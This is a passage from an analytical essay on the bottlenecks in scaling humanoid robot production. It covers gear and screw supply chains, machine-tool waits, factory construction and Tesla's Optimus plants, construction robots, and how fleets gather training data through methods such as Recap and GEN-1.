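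Reducer makers are also expanding, though more slowly than Eyou. Laifual, another Chinese maker of strain wave reducers, raised its monthly capacity from 39,600 at the end of 2025 to 64,800 in July 2026, according to a company statement on Quamnet. That pace would double capacity about every ten months. Laifual was using up to 95 percent of its capacity and had orders for more than 400,000 reducers, which is over six months of output. Leaderdrive's sales of reducers and metal parts grew 46 percent in 2025, and its new orders grew 56 percent.

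These parts take a substantial amount of labour to make. Leaderdrive has between 1,000 and 1,800 employees, according to The Post-Journal. If each works 2,000 hours a year and the hours divide between products in proportion to revenue, a reducer takes roughly 3 to 7 hours, including the work of managers and engineers. Twelve reducers would take about 35 to 85 hours, compared with 8 to 24 hours of final assembly in a large plant. The estimate is crude, since Leaderdrive also exports reducers, which would lower the hours for each one. It still suggests that robots could save more labour in gear factories than on the final assembly line. Those savings would make reducers cheaper, but would increase the supply only if the factories also had enough machines.

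Robot labour may help more with force sensors. The sensors that measure forces in all directions at a robot's wrist or ankle need careful calibration, and McKinsey notes that makers have automated little of this work. Robots could move sensors between test loads day and night, although the factory would also need more calibration equipment.

### The machines that make the parts

Reducer and screw factories can expand only as fast as they get machine tools. These tools also contain precision gears, screws and motors, which creates a second loop that the production loop depends on. For example, a shortage of good screws can delay the grinders needed to make more screws.

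In a reply to the stock exchange, Leaderdrive said it wants to make planetary roller screws for humanoids and needs thread grinders accurate to a few micrometres. It said only a few German and Japanese companies can produce suitable grinders in quantity, and delivery usually takes 12 to 24 months. Repairs and spare parts are slow to arrive, and the makers don't give customers access to the key grinding settings and control systems.

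Leaderdrive therefore buys its grinders from Jiangsu Juanji, a Chinese company with the same controlling shareholders. The exchange had asked Leaderdrive to justify these purchases, so Leaderdrive had good reason to emphasise how scarce the alternatives are. It described imported grinders as costing on the order of 10 million yuan each, but its price comparison lists a German model at €600,000 to €1 million, or roughly 5 to 8 million yuan. Juanji's grinders cost 1.5 to 2 million yuan, and Leaderdrive says they grind the long internal threads of nuts 100 to 300 percent faster than imported machines or the usual method with an angled grinding arm.

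Leaderdrive and Juanji supply each other. In 2025, Leaderdrive bought 19 machine tools from Juanji, up from 9 the year before. Juanji bought 54 precision rotary tables from Leaderdrive, up from 14, along with hundreds of actuators and motor drives. The rotary table in Juanji's grinder contains Leaderdrive's strain wave reducers. Reducers therefore go into the grinders that make screws for humanoids, which resembles the circular processes in von Neumann's model. The loop is incomplete because Juanji still buys the grinder's guides, position-measuring scales and screws from leading foreign makers.

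Robots play only a small part in building precision machines, even at FANUC, where they help people with the heavy parts. At many manufacturers, fitters still scrape the sliding surfaces flat by hand, repeatedly checking and correcting them. A robot with a fine enough sense of touch might learn to do this. Until then, adding robots to a gear factory does little to help the company that makes its grinders.

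The wait for new machines has a large effect on fast growth. If a screw maker wants to double its output every six months and new grinders take 18 months to arrive, it must order enough today for eight times its present output. Few companies would take that risk based on a forecast. Faster delivery would help even without more robot labour. In the earlier build-delay examples, halving a two-year delay shortens the doubling time of the robot stock by a quarter to a third.

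### Will these limits last?

Denain and Rivière expect that reducers could still limit production, but only at a much higher level. They point out that reducers are far easier to make than computer chips, with tolerances in micrometres instead of nanometres and no need for clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers accept lower profits and invest heavily, as they did in solar panels and electric-car batteries. Their suppliers and customers are often nearby, so they can test and change a design faster than Japanese companies whose partners are scattered.

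Recent sales support this view. Leaderdrive's total revenue rose 47 percent in 2025, while Harmonic Drive Systems' rose 7 percent. Chinese companies supplied only 10 percent of China's high-end strain wave reducers in 2020, but Leaderdrive now claims to outsell its Japanese rival in China. Companies from related industries are also entering the market. Jiangsu Yuchuan, which makes reducers for electric cars, has begun mass-producing robot joints, according to the Nantong government's *Rudong firm drives dual-track growth in EV parts and robotics* (2026). Investors also seem willing to pay for growth. Laifual is spending about 55 percent of the proceeds from its stock-market listing on capacity, and Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* reports that Leaderdrive wants to raise money for the same purpose.

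McKinsey is more cautious, arguing that makers of strain wave reducers cannot add capacity as fast as electronics companies can, because they need special tools, measuring equipment and lengthy testing before customers accept their parts. Roller screws have even fewer suppliers and few substitutes.

Juanji's history supports this caution. The company started in 2020, its owners put more than 100 million yuan into research, and its control-system team is led by someone with over twenty years in the field. Even so, Leaderdrive dates the major progress on its grinder to 2025, and a fifth of the screws still fail. Sun makes a similar argument about joints. He predicts that companies founded after 2023 will struggle with mass production, though Eyou gains if investors believe this.

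The two sides are partly talking about different problems. Laifual's expansion shows how fast a company can grow once it knows how to make a part, and Juanji's shows how long it can take to learn. A demand shock would speed up expansion much more than learning. It would also resolve what McKinsey calls a scaling dilemma, in which suppliers will not build dedicated lines until orders are large, and orders stay small because parts are expensive. Some experts believe the capacity to build humanoids already exceeds demand, according to The Post-Journal.

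More labour would do little to solve either problem. AI might do more if it could diagnose a faulty grinding process as well as an engineer with twenty years of experience, because one plant's solution could then spread to every other plant with the same machines. Such a system would need measurements from the grinders and someone to carry out its instructions, but not a humanoid body.

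## Building the factories

Even with enough parts, robot makers can expand only as fast as they get new factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 million square metres) of floor space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's Gigafactory in Texas. Robots could do some of the construction, but factory projects also involve many months of waiting for permits, machines and test results, which extra labour does little to shorten.

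### How long a factory takes

Tesla's plant in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière consider the plant one of the better comparisons for robot factories, because assembling a humanoid is mechanically similar to assembling a car. They find that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and can take as little as 6 to 9, while equivalent projects in most Western countries take two years or more. The fast Chinese plants did not depend on construction robots, so a Western company that could match their schedule would save a year or more with human builders and ordinary equipment.

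Converting an existing car plant is the quickest option in the West. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully refitting an American assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. Their example is Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which has 3 million square feet of floor space and took 8 to 10 months to convert from combustion cars to electric ones. A car plant already has a building, a large power supply and a trained workforce, so the company can start installing machines almost immediately. Conversion offers less of an advantage in China, where a new plant can be ready just as soon.

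### What each stage waits for

The table gives rough durations for the stages of building and ramping up a large new plant in a Western country. The time to build the structure is based on Tesla's Texas site, the longest equipment wait on orders for precision grinders, and the longest production ramp on Tesla's Fremont plant. The other ranges are illustrative, and the actual times for those stages vary a lot from place to place.

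| Stage | Rough duration | What it mostly waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 3 to 18 months | Approvals |
| Grid connection | 1 to 4 years | Approvals, transformers, new power lines |
| Ground works | 2 to 4 months | Labour, weather, curing concrete |
| Structure | 4 to 8 months | Labour, steel deliveries, curing concrete |
| Building services (power, water, ventilation) | 4 to 8 months | Labour, deliveries |
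| Equipment orders | 6 to 24 months | Machine makers |
| Installation | 2 to 6 months | Skilled labour |
| Line qualification | 2 to 6 months | Testing and debugging |
| Production ramp | Weeks to over a year | Debugging, parts, training |

These durations add up to far more than two years, but the stages overlap. A company can order machines before it has a permit, and electricians can wire one end of a building while the other end still has no roof. The opening date depends on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which engineers call the critical path.

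More workers, human or robotic, help most with ground works, structure, building services and installation. Even in these stages, a larger crew can't speed up some steps, such as the hardening of concrete. Engineers conventionally rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, though builders can often put weight on it sooner and some mixes set faster.

During line qualification, engineers run trial products through the machines, measure the results and correct faults until the line reliably makes good products. One fault often hides another, so doubling the number of engineers rarely halves the time. Denain and Rivière consider this work inside the building more important than the building itself. They expect training to cause less delay, since most factory jobs need no advanced skills and new staff can learn them during construction.

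The wait for precision grinders can determine how soon a gear factory opens. Leaderdrive says they take 12 to 24 months to arrive. If the company orders them on the first day, then needs three months to install them and three more to qualify the line, the factory opens after 18 to 30 months, even if the building is finished sooner.

### Tesla's two projects

Tesla is converting one plant and building another at the same time. At Fremont, it stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May 2026 and converted their line to Optimus production, Lambert reports. By August the plant was making several hundred robots a week, which suggests the conversion took about three months.

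That figure makes the project look better than it was, because the line was far from finished. Tesla's second-quarter report still listed its Optimus plants in California and Texas as under construction, according to 金融界's *曝特斯拉得州 Optimus 机器人工厂主结构接近完工，投产仍需时日* (2026). In late October, Owens described the Fremont output as "early production". If the line needs at least another year after that to reach its full rate, as Musk expects, the whole conversion will have taken at least 17 months. Most of that time will have been spent debugging and ramping up the line in a building that already existed.

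凤凰网's *特斯拉得州机器人工厂主结构接近完工 稳步推进2027年量产计划* (2026) dates the start of mass production at Fremont to January 2026. The converted line was still making cars then, so any robots built that month must have come from a smaller line elsewhere.

*Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tesla broke ground in Texas at the end of March 2026, on a site that workers had only just cleared. Drone video from mid-September showed the steel frame about five column spacings short of the building's northern edge. Crews were already pouring concrete on three floors behind it. 凤凰网 notes that Tesla saved time on its first Texas factory in the same way, by raising steel at one end while concrete set at the other.

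Joe Tegtmeyer, who films the site, expects production to begin in late 2027, about 20 months after groundbreaking. That would be faster than the Western norm but more than twice as long as the Shanghai plant took. The frame will take six to seven of those months, so even if robots could have put it up overnight, the plant would still have taken more than a year.

Tesla's goal for the Texas plant is 10 million robots a year, which looks very high for one building. The plant will be over 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) long, almost as long as Tesla's existing factory there, and slightly narrower. Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid plant will make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the figure for cars, so a plant of this size would make around 500,000. To reach 10 million, Tesla would have to make about 20 times as many robots per square foot or put up many more buildings.

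### Robots that already work on building sites

Construction robots have had some of their best results on solar farms. A large farm has hundreds of thousands of identical panels in straight rows, which makes it about the easiest building site for a robot.

By March 2026, four robots from Maximo had installed 100 megawatts of panels at the Bellefield solar farm in California, a tenth of the site's planned solar capacity. CleanTechnica's *More Solar Power, 2x Faster With Maximo Robots* (2026) reports that crews working with the robots installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these* (2026) gives the output as 400 to 500 panels a shift. If that is one robot's output in eight hours, each robot needs two or three people.

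In one trial, the contractor Rosendin's robots installed 350 panels in an eight-hour shift with two people assisting, according to ENR's *Rosendin Electric Deploys Custom Robots to Install Solar Panels*. That is 22 panels per person per hour, close to Maximo's best. Rosendin's robots appear to be four times as fast as human workers, and Maximo's only twice as fast, because the two comparisons use different human baselines. Rosendin's traditional crew installed 100 to 120 panels in ten hours, while Maximo's figures imply that a single person could install about that many.

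Panels stand on steel piles, which other robots can drive into the ground. When Built Robotics launched its pile driver in 2023, it estimated that the machine and two people could install 300 piles a day, compared with 100 for a conventional team (pv magazine, 2023). Experience since then suggests a smaller gain. In ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects*, the company's chief executive, Noah Ready-Campbell, says that on some projects the robots do 2.5 times as much work in a week when they run 24 hours a day.

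A crew on a 50-hour week works less than a third of the hours in a week. If the robots ran almost nonstop, they drove piles at about three quarters of the crew's hourly pace but drove more in total by working longer hours.

Robots have also begun to prepare the ground for factories. Bedrock Robotics fits ordinary excavators with sensors and computers that let them dig without a driver. On the 130-acre site of a future factory in the American Southwest, its machines moved more than 65,000 cubic yards (50,000 cubic metres) of earth and rock, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*. In August 2026, after a year of supervised tests, the company began running excavators with empty cabs on several American sites, Construction Dive reported.

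At the factory site, people still drove the trucks that took the earth away. An excavator can fill a truck in minutes, but each truck needs a driver for the whole trip, so an automated excavator replaces only one of several people. Digging faster would help only if there were enough trucks to keep up.

Indoors, robots are good at marking and drilling, where they can take every position directly from the digital plans. BuildOps' *Construction Robotics by the Numbers* describes a robot that prints a building's layout on the floor. With one worker, it took 44 hours to do a job that took a two-person crew 348 hours.

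The toolmaker DEWALT and August Robotics have built a robot that drills the holes for bolting server racks to the floors of data centres. Oitzman (2026) reports in *9 weeks to 9 days* that marking and drilling usually take eight or nine weeks, but four robots need only seven to nine days. The cost per hole fell from more than $60 to around $20. The makers say the robots saved a total of 80 weeks across ten projects (August Robotics, *DEWALT Unveils the World’s First Downward Drilling, Fleet-Capable Robot*).

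The robots saved these eight weeks on one task, so the data centres opened eight weeks earlier only if all the other work was waiting for the holes. In a two-year project, that would be at most about 8 percent of the total time. The robots could be just as useful in a robot factory, where many machines also need bolting down.

Drilling into ceilings is slow and tiring for people, who have to hold the drill above their heads. Hilti's ceiling-drilling robot can drill about 500 holes a day with one operator, on a job where three human crews would drill 300 in total. But it cannot hang the pipes and cables that the holes are for.

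Most contractors use robots for even less than this. In a survey reported in BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), 45 percent named layout as a use and 35 percent named scanning finished work. No more than 6 percent named any other use. No company had made robots a standard part of its operations, although 16 percent regularly used them across projects.

A contractor that wanted to automate a whole factory project would need many types of robot. Nick Hegeman of Maximo told PV Tech that each type changes how a builder plans, buys materials and moves them around the site, and that adopting ten types at once would be impossible. A humanoid that could do many jobs might avoid this problem.

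### Humanoids on building sites

Building sites seem well suited to humanoids, since the stairs, ladders, scaffolding and tools are made for people. So far, humanoids are very slow there. Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, tested a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, on an active site. Two operators tried each task ten times, controlling the robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset and foot pedals.

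In one task, the robot picked up a hand tool, carried it about four metres and put it in a bin. It succeeded every time but took 72 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds for a person. In the other, it painted a sheet of paper with a roller, which took 149 seconds, compared with 47 for a person. It succeeded in 80 percent of attempts, and most failures came from a poor grip on the roller. Its motors also overheated during long sessions.

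At those speeds, a robot working for 24 hours would paint about as much as a person does in one shift, but carry only as many tools as a person does in 80 minutes. It would also need an operator the whole time, which would increase the labour needed. For now, its main benefits are keeping workers away from danger and recording data that could train later robots to do the work alone. Some of the slowness comes from the controls rather than the robot, since the operator who had used virtual reality before was about a quarter faster at both tasks.

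*Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) warns that sending humanoids straight onto construction sites would be inefficient and raise safety concerns for both robots and workers, and proposes that they first learn from how people do the work. Humanoids may be useful sooner inside a finished building, where they could carry parts and bolt down machines on a flat, dry floor. That work is closer to what they already do in factories, but it comes late in the project. Much of the wiring and alignment would also need better hands than most humanoids have.

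### What faster building work could save

Suppose a factory takes 10 months to build, and the speed of labour limits progress for half of that time. If robots do that work three times as fast, the project takes 5 + 5/3, or about 6.7 months. Even with infinitely fast labour, it would take 5 months, because permits, deliveries, curing and debugging would take as long as before.

The effect on the robot stock would be smaller still. In the earlier build-delay model, with a = 1, a 10-month delay gives a doubling time of 13.8 months. The doubling time falls to 12.2 months if the delay is cut to 6.7 months, and to 11.3 months if the delay is cut to 5 months.

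Today's construction robots do much less than half of the work on a factory. If they did a tenth of the project five times as fast, the 10-month build would still take 9.2 months. In the West, approvals and deliveries may take up a larger share of the schedule. If 8 months of a two-year project depended on the speed of labour, tripling that speed would cut the total to just under 19 months. Converting a car plant would take at most half as long as building a new factory, even with human labour.

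Robots that work as fast as people could triple the pace of construction on a site that runs one eight-hour shift a day, because they could work day and night. The advantage over human night shifts is greatest on remote sites, which may not have enough workers for three shifts. Neighbours may object to the noise at night whether people or robots do the work.

The work before and after an automated task also has to keep up. With TyBot, a robot that ties steel reinforcing bars together before workers pour the concrete, two people can do the daily work of six. But TyBot can tie only bars that a human crew has already laid, so running it all night would not help much unless that crew also worked faster.

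Spare hours are still valuable when something goes wrong. Ready-Campbell told ENR that one late crew can upset the schedule of every crew behind it, and that a robot can catch up by working through the night. Robots may also help crews reach full speed sooner. Hegeman says that solar crews normally take two to three months to reach their full rate, while crews with Maximo's robots take weeks. Both benefits could shorten a project, but comparisons of hourly output don't include them.

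### Copying one factory many times

Companies can also build faster by reusing one design. The second plant needs no new drawings, its owner knows which machines to order, and engineers have already found many of the faults in the production line. Eyou's plan for 30 copies of its joint assembly line in Wuxi relies on this.

Building factories in parallel makes each wave of new factories larger, though no single factory opens sooner. Denain and Rivière estimate that a plant the size of a Tesla Gigafactory takes 2,000 people to build, so 20 such plants would take 40,000. If construction of all 20 started at once in China, they could open within about a year and would together have room to make 10 million humanoids annually. Each would still need its own permits and power supply, and all 20 would order the same machines at the same time.

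Copying a line too early is risky, because every copy would have the same faults. Tesla is partly taking this risk by putting up the Texas building for its second-generation Optimus line while engineers at Fremont are still trying out different production designs. The overlap could save a year or more if Tesla settles the design before it installs the Texas machines. Otherwise, the building will sit idle until the machines are installed.

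Some of the building work can be moved into a factory. According to MIT News, Charge Robotics takes a portable factory to solar farm sites, where machines assemble and install whole sections of the farm. The system automates all the mechanical work except pile driving. The same approach could work for robot factories if companies delivered production lines in tested modules. Robots would then assemble the modules indoors, where robots work best, and the modules would need less debugging on site.

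### Fewer workers or less time

Replacing builders with robots would save little labour per humanoid. If 2,000 people work 2,000 hours a year on a plant for two years, they put in 8 million hours. If the plant then makes 500,000 humanoids a year, that is 16 hours per robot when spread over the first year at full output, or 1.6 hours when spread over ten years, compared with the 1,000 hours it takes to make a robot in the earlier example. These figures exclude the labour needed to make the steel, concrete and machines, which robots on the building site would not reduce.

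There are also plenty of builders for an industry of this size. The 40,000 people needed for 20 plants are about half a percent of the roughly eight million who work in American construction. US spending on factory construction was 21 percent lower in July 2026 than a year before, according to Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency*, so some experienced crews may be looking for work.

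Worker shortages still delay individual projects. In a 2026 survey cited in the same article, 42 percent of construction firms reported delays because they or their subcontractors lacked workers. Electricians and people who can install precision machines take years to train, and a boom in robot factories would compete with data centres for them. Robots that could do these jobs would save time as well as labour.

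Opening a factory sooner helps the production loop far more than saving labor on its construction. A plant that makes 500,000 humanoids a year makes about 42,000 a month, so opening it a month early puts that many more robots to work by any later date, provided that parts are available and the line runs at full speed. Saving a month's work by all 2,000 builders without opening the plant earlier would free about 330,000 hours of labor, enough to make about 330 robots.

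In the BuiltWorlds survey, 39 percent of contractors gave accuracy as a reason for using robots and 32 percent gave reducing manual effort, but only 13 percent gave meeting deadlines. A robot maker in a hurry to build a factory might instead buy construction robots only for the few tasks that determine when the factory is finished, and leave the rest to people even where a robot would be cheaper.

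## Robots that gather training data for robots

Once a factory is running, people still have to do every task that its robots can't. Developers extend what robots can do mainly by training the robots' control software on recordings of physical work. Robots can help make these recordings, but the largest known set so far has come from people.

### Why robots are short of data

Language models learned from trillions of words already on the internet. Robots have no similar source, as Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) notes. Training a robot requires recordings that pair what its sensors detected at each moment with the movement that followed, and hardly anyone made such recordings before developers needed them. An ordinary video of someone tightening a bolt doesn't record the force on the spanner or the exact angle of each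 finger.

Learning by trial and error is also more expensive for robots than for language models, which can cheaply fail at a maths problem thousands of times. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues note in *RL Token* that every attempt by a real robot takes time and every failure adds wear. Google once ran an "arm farm" where robots practised around the clock, but it has since closed, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*.

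Much of the existing data comes from teleoperation, which records the exact commands that made a robot do a task. Developers can therefore train on the commands directly, but each hour of data takes at least an hour of an operator's time. Generalist, an American robotics company, says the recorded movements tend to be slow and jerky because operators can't feel what the robot touches, their commands arrive late and they often can't see well.

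Generalist instead records people who use cheap wearable devices and handheld grippers with sensors while doing ordinary work in homes, warehouses and factories. By April 2026 the company had more than half a million hours of these recordings, and it used no robot data in the general training of its GEN-1 model.

Simulation can provide almost unlimited practice, and it works well for walking. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) reports that Figure trained a robot to climb stairs in simulation and needed no further training in the real world. Handling objects is harder to simulate. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a study from NVIDIA and two universities, Xiao, Xie and colleagues had three coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) teach a robot to push a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed with a real robot, where friction and the block's movements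 were less predictable. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that simulated experience can add to physical measurements but cannot replace them.

The last of the four sources is the robots' own attempts at a task, and it is the only one that grows automatically as more robots go to work.

### How a fleet learns from its own work

A robot trained only to imitate people can often learn to complete a task on half its attempts, but rarely on all of them. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) explains that a small mistake, such as gripping a box slightly off-centre, puts the robot in a situation its training data didn't cover. It is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, and the errors build up until it fails. Letting the robot practise helps because developers can see the mistakes it actually makes.

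Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence turns this practice into better software, using a method called Recap:

1. Developers train a general model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. They then train it further on demonstrations of one task.
2. Robots attempt the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over by teleoperation when the robot goes wrong.
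3. Developers train a second model, the value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps the robot still needs to finish.
4. They use these predictions to label each action as good or bad.
5. They retrain the control model on all the data, including the failures, with the labels attached. From then on, they instruct it to choose actions of the kind labelled good.
6. They test the new version, copy it to the robots and start again from step 2.

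The labels depend on whether an action saved time. If the value function predicts 100 remaining steps and, ten steps later, predicts 80, the robot is ten steps ahead of the expected 90. If it predicts 120 instead, the robot is 30 steps behind. Comparing predictions in this way helps trace a failure to its cause. For example, a robot may fail to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle much earlier, and the prediction should worsen at that point.

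Two rounds of practice were enough for large improvements:

| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50 percent more items per hour |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with them | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up | 600, without corrections | 97 percent success |

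The gains were not always immediate, and box output fell after the first round, then doubled. In the labour equation, doubling output per hour doubles the robot's efficiency at that task. The trained robots also assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory without interruption.

Even if every box attempt had lasted the full ten minutes allowed, a round would have taken only 160 robot-hours, about a week for one robot working day and night. But people had to judge the attempts, correct mistakes and put everything back for the next try, so collecting data this way uses up some of the labour the robots are supposed to save.

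In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting customers upload data, train its models further and run them on their own robots. A robot maker could now run this kind of loop without developing a general model itself. Tesla is collecting its own data with its first Optimus robots.

### What more data buys

Generalist tested whether robot skill improves predictably with data. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings, with over 10,000 more hours being added each week. The company trained versions of the model on different amounts of this data, then gave each the same extra training on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. It measured how well each version predicted the next movement in recordings left out of its training.

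More data reduced the error on all 16 sets. The improvement followed a power law,

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where L is the prediction error, D is the amount of general training data, and D_c and α are constants for a given task. A larger α means that extra data helps more. The model also had to be large enough. Versions with 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued. In blind comparisons on real robots, more general training also raised the success rate.

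GEN-1 followed in April 2026. It averaged a 99 percent success rate on the tasks Generalist compared, versus 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent for models without general training. It needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. One robot sorted car parts into kits for more than an hour without help, and another serviced robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times in a row.

The extra data probably contributed less to this jump than Generalist's other changes, which included more computing power, better training methods and practice on the tasks themselves. The data set had not quite doubled, which would cut prediction errors by only about 17 percent if α were 0.3, yet failures fell from 36 percent to 1 percent. This comparison is rough, since a small gain in predicting movements could prevent many failures over a long task.

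Long runs of success can also make a robot look more reliable than the evidence shows. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if none of n attempts fail, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. After 200 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. A humanoid hand with 100 small parts would require a robot to fit each part with 99.99 percent reliability, and showing that the robot can do this takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

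The newest model learns simple tasks much faster. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports tests on ten short tasks such as opening jars and zips. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no further training, the model succeeded 59 percent of the time. After a very small amount of training on about 50 demonstrations per task, or five minutes of data, it succeeded 83 percent of the time. It could also learn from a demonstration recorded in simulation, although its general training included no simulated demonstrations.

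Workers in a robot factory might be able to show a robot a new job once, in minutes, and then let it practise. Tesla's robots still need several days to learn a basic task. Learning from a single demonstration would be most useful where jobs change often, since a longer training period matters less for a robot that does the same job for a year.

### Practice on robot parts

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to building a robot, in which a robot uses an electric screwdriver to drive a screw 3 millimetres wide into a robot arm. The robot has to line up the tip of the screwdriver with the screw to within a fraction of a millimetre. The tip is about 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, so small wrist movements become larger at the screw.

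Retraining a large model after every attempt would be far too slow, so Physical Intelligence leaves the large model unchanged and has it pass a compact summary of its input to two much smaller networks. One adjusts the large model's proposed movement, and the other predicts whether the adjustment will help. Both are small enough to update hundreds of times a second on the robot itself, so the robot can learn from each attempt before making the next.

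Xu and colleagues report that success on the screw task rose from 20 to 65 percent within a few hours of practice. That is still far too low for a production line. If a robot noticed each failure and could try again with the same odds, it would need up to nine attempts per screw to reach 99.99 percent success. In practice, a screw that goes in crooked can ruin the thread and make another attempt impossible.

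The robot did better at plugging in a network cable. After training, the final insertion typically took about 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for a person using teleoperation and 4.6 seconds for the original model. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than the best human demonstration. Connecting cables is a large part of assembling a humanoid, though many of its cables have to run through narrow limbs rather than plug into an open socket.

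The robot learned this from 15 minutes of data, but the session took two hours because of resets and other delays. If people have to reset the parts each time, practice takes far more labour than the recording time indicates.

### Letting AI agents run the practice

Xiao and colleagues tried to remove people from most of this work. They built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. People first helped the agents write programs for keeping the arms within safe limits, judging whether an attempt had succeeded and putting the objects back. After that, the agents worked without human help. They read research papers, changed the training software, ran attempts on the robots and studied the results. They also shared their programs, so an agent could copy an idea that had worked at another station.

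The tasks included placing pins in 4-millimetre holes, seating graphics cards in a computer's motherboard and cutting a cable tie. The agents produced control software that reached 99 percent success on several tasks, but Xiao and colleagues allowed eight tries within each attempt. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44 percent of them would still reach 99 percent overall. Repeated tries may be acceptable when a pin misses its hole, but less so when a bad try can damage an expensive part.

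Adding robots gave faster results but used each robot less efficiently:

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours |
| Inserting pins | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes |

Eight robots needed roughly three times as many robot-hours as one. Each of the eight spent a smaller share of its time moving, because the agents spent more time summarising one another's work. The amount of text the agents processed also grew faster than the number of robots, particularly from four robots to eight.

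This is a reason to spread robots over different tasks. If eight tasks were each as hard as pushing the block, eight robots working separately could learn all of them in about 5 hours. The same robots would take 16 hours if they worked together on one task at a time. Putting all the robots on one task makes more sense when a single unsolved task is holding up a production line.

After the pin task, the agents wrote a summary of what had worked. Other agents received the summary, but not the recordings or the trained software, and used it to reach a high success rate with the graphics cards. Coding agents could share such summaries between factories whose robots have different arms, grippers or cameras.

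Clark points out in *Import AI 463* that the method works only for tasks that a computer can judge and reset. A robot factory already does some of both, since test stands check finished joints and the line brings a new set of parts after every cycle. But a trapped cable may cause trouble only after the robot's cover is on, and the factory then has to work out which of hundreds of earlier movements caused the problem.

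### What a growing fleet would gain

If the robot stock keeps doubling at a steady rate and each robot records the same number of hours a year, the total data doubles at that rate too. How quickly errors fall depends on the exponent in the power law. In a very rough measurement from GEN-1.5, going from one demonstration to about 50 cut failures from 41 to 17 percent, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.22. But the method also changed between the two tests, and the extra demonstrations were all of the tested task, so the exponent for general data could be quite different.

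| Exponent | Data needed to halve errors | Time if data double every year | Time if data double every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 23 times as much | 4.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.3 | 10 times as much | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 years | 1 year |

High reliability is a long way off at these rates. At an exponent of 0.3, cutting failures from 4 percent to 0.4 percent would take more than 2,000 times as much data, or about 11 years if the data doubles every year. Targeted practice is much quicker. Recap roughly halved the failure rate on its hardest tasks with a modest amount of practice on each. A robot maker that wants its robots to drive screws better would therefore do better to have a few of them practise that task than to wait for the whole fleet to grow.

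Robots have a clearer advantage once data sets become very large. At $30 an hour, half a million hours of people's time costs $15 million, far less than a factory. If each halving of errors takes ten times as much data, the next halving would cost $150 million and the one after that $1.5 billion. But robots whose work already covers their cost can record data as they work. A thousand of them, each working 5,000 hours a year, would produce 5 million hours of data a year, ten times what Generalist had collected in total by April 2026.

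Many of those hours would be nearly identical, however. A robot that fits the same screw all year sees almost nothing new after the first few weeks. Statisticians estimate the value of n similar observations as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 runs of one task are worth about 91 independent ones, and a million runs are worth only 100. If the million runs covered 100 unrelated tasks instead, they would be worth about 9,900.

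Generalist also found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than the amount, but its evidence is modest. Among models trained on eight different data sets, prediction errors on tasks requiring dexterity differed by at most 5 percent. If α were 0.3, about 16 percent more data would have the same effect.

Repetition is still useful for finding rare faults. A robot that fits 120 screws an hour and fails once in 10,000 attempts will make a mistake about every 83 hours, so it would need months to collect a few dozen examples. A thousand robots doing the same job would record 12 failures an hour. A company could keep those failures and discard most of the successes to save storage and training time.

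### The dispute over touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, doubts that more of the same kind of data will make robots dexterous. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which robots barely record. If he is right, a larger fleet won't solve the problem, because its recordings will lack the same touch data.

A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, according to Inference Magazine, while two robot hands it mentions have 17 and 94 touch sensors. People can also feel differences in texture of a few nanometres. ARIA, a British research agency, is paying three groups to develop better touch sensors, including an electronic skin that detects force, strain and temperature. Inference Magazine expects AI to speed up this research but not to replace physical tests, such as checking whether a sensor survives a month of heavy use.

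One reply to Brooks is that robots can do precise work without much sense of touch. The Physical Intelligence robots that plug in cables and drive screws have simple two-fingered grippers with no touch sensors in the fingers. Their software relies on cameras and joint positions. Teleoperators also do many household tasks with little or no feeling from the robot's hands, and better software should be able to do any task they can do this way.

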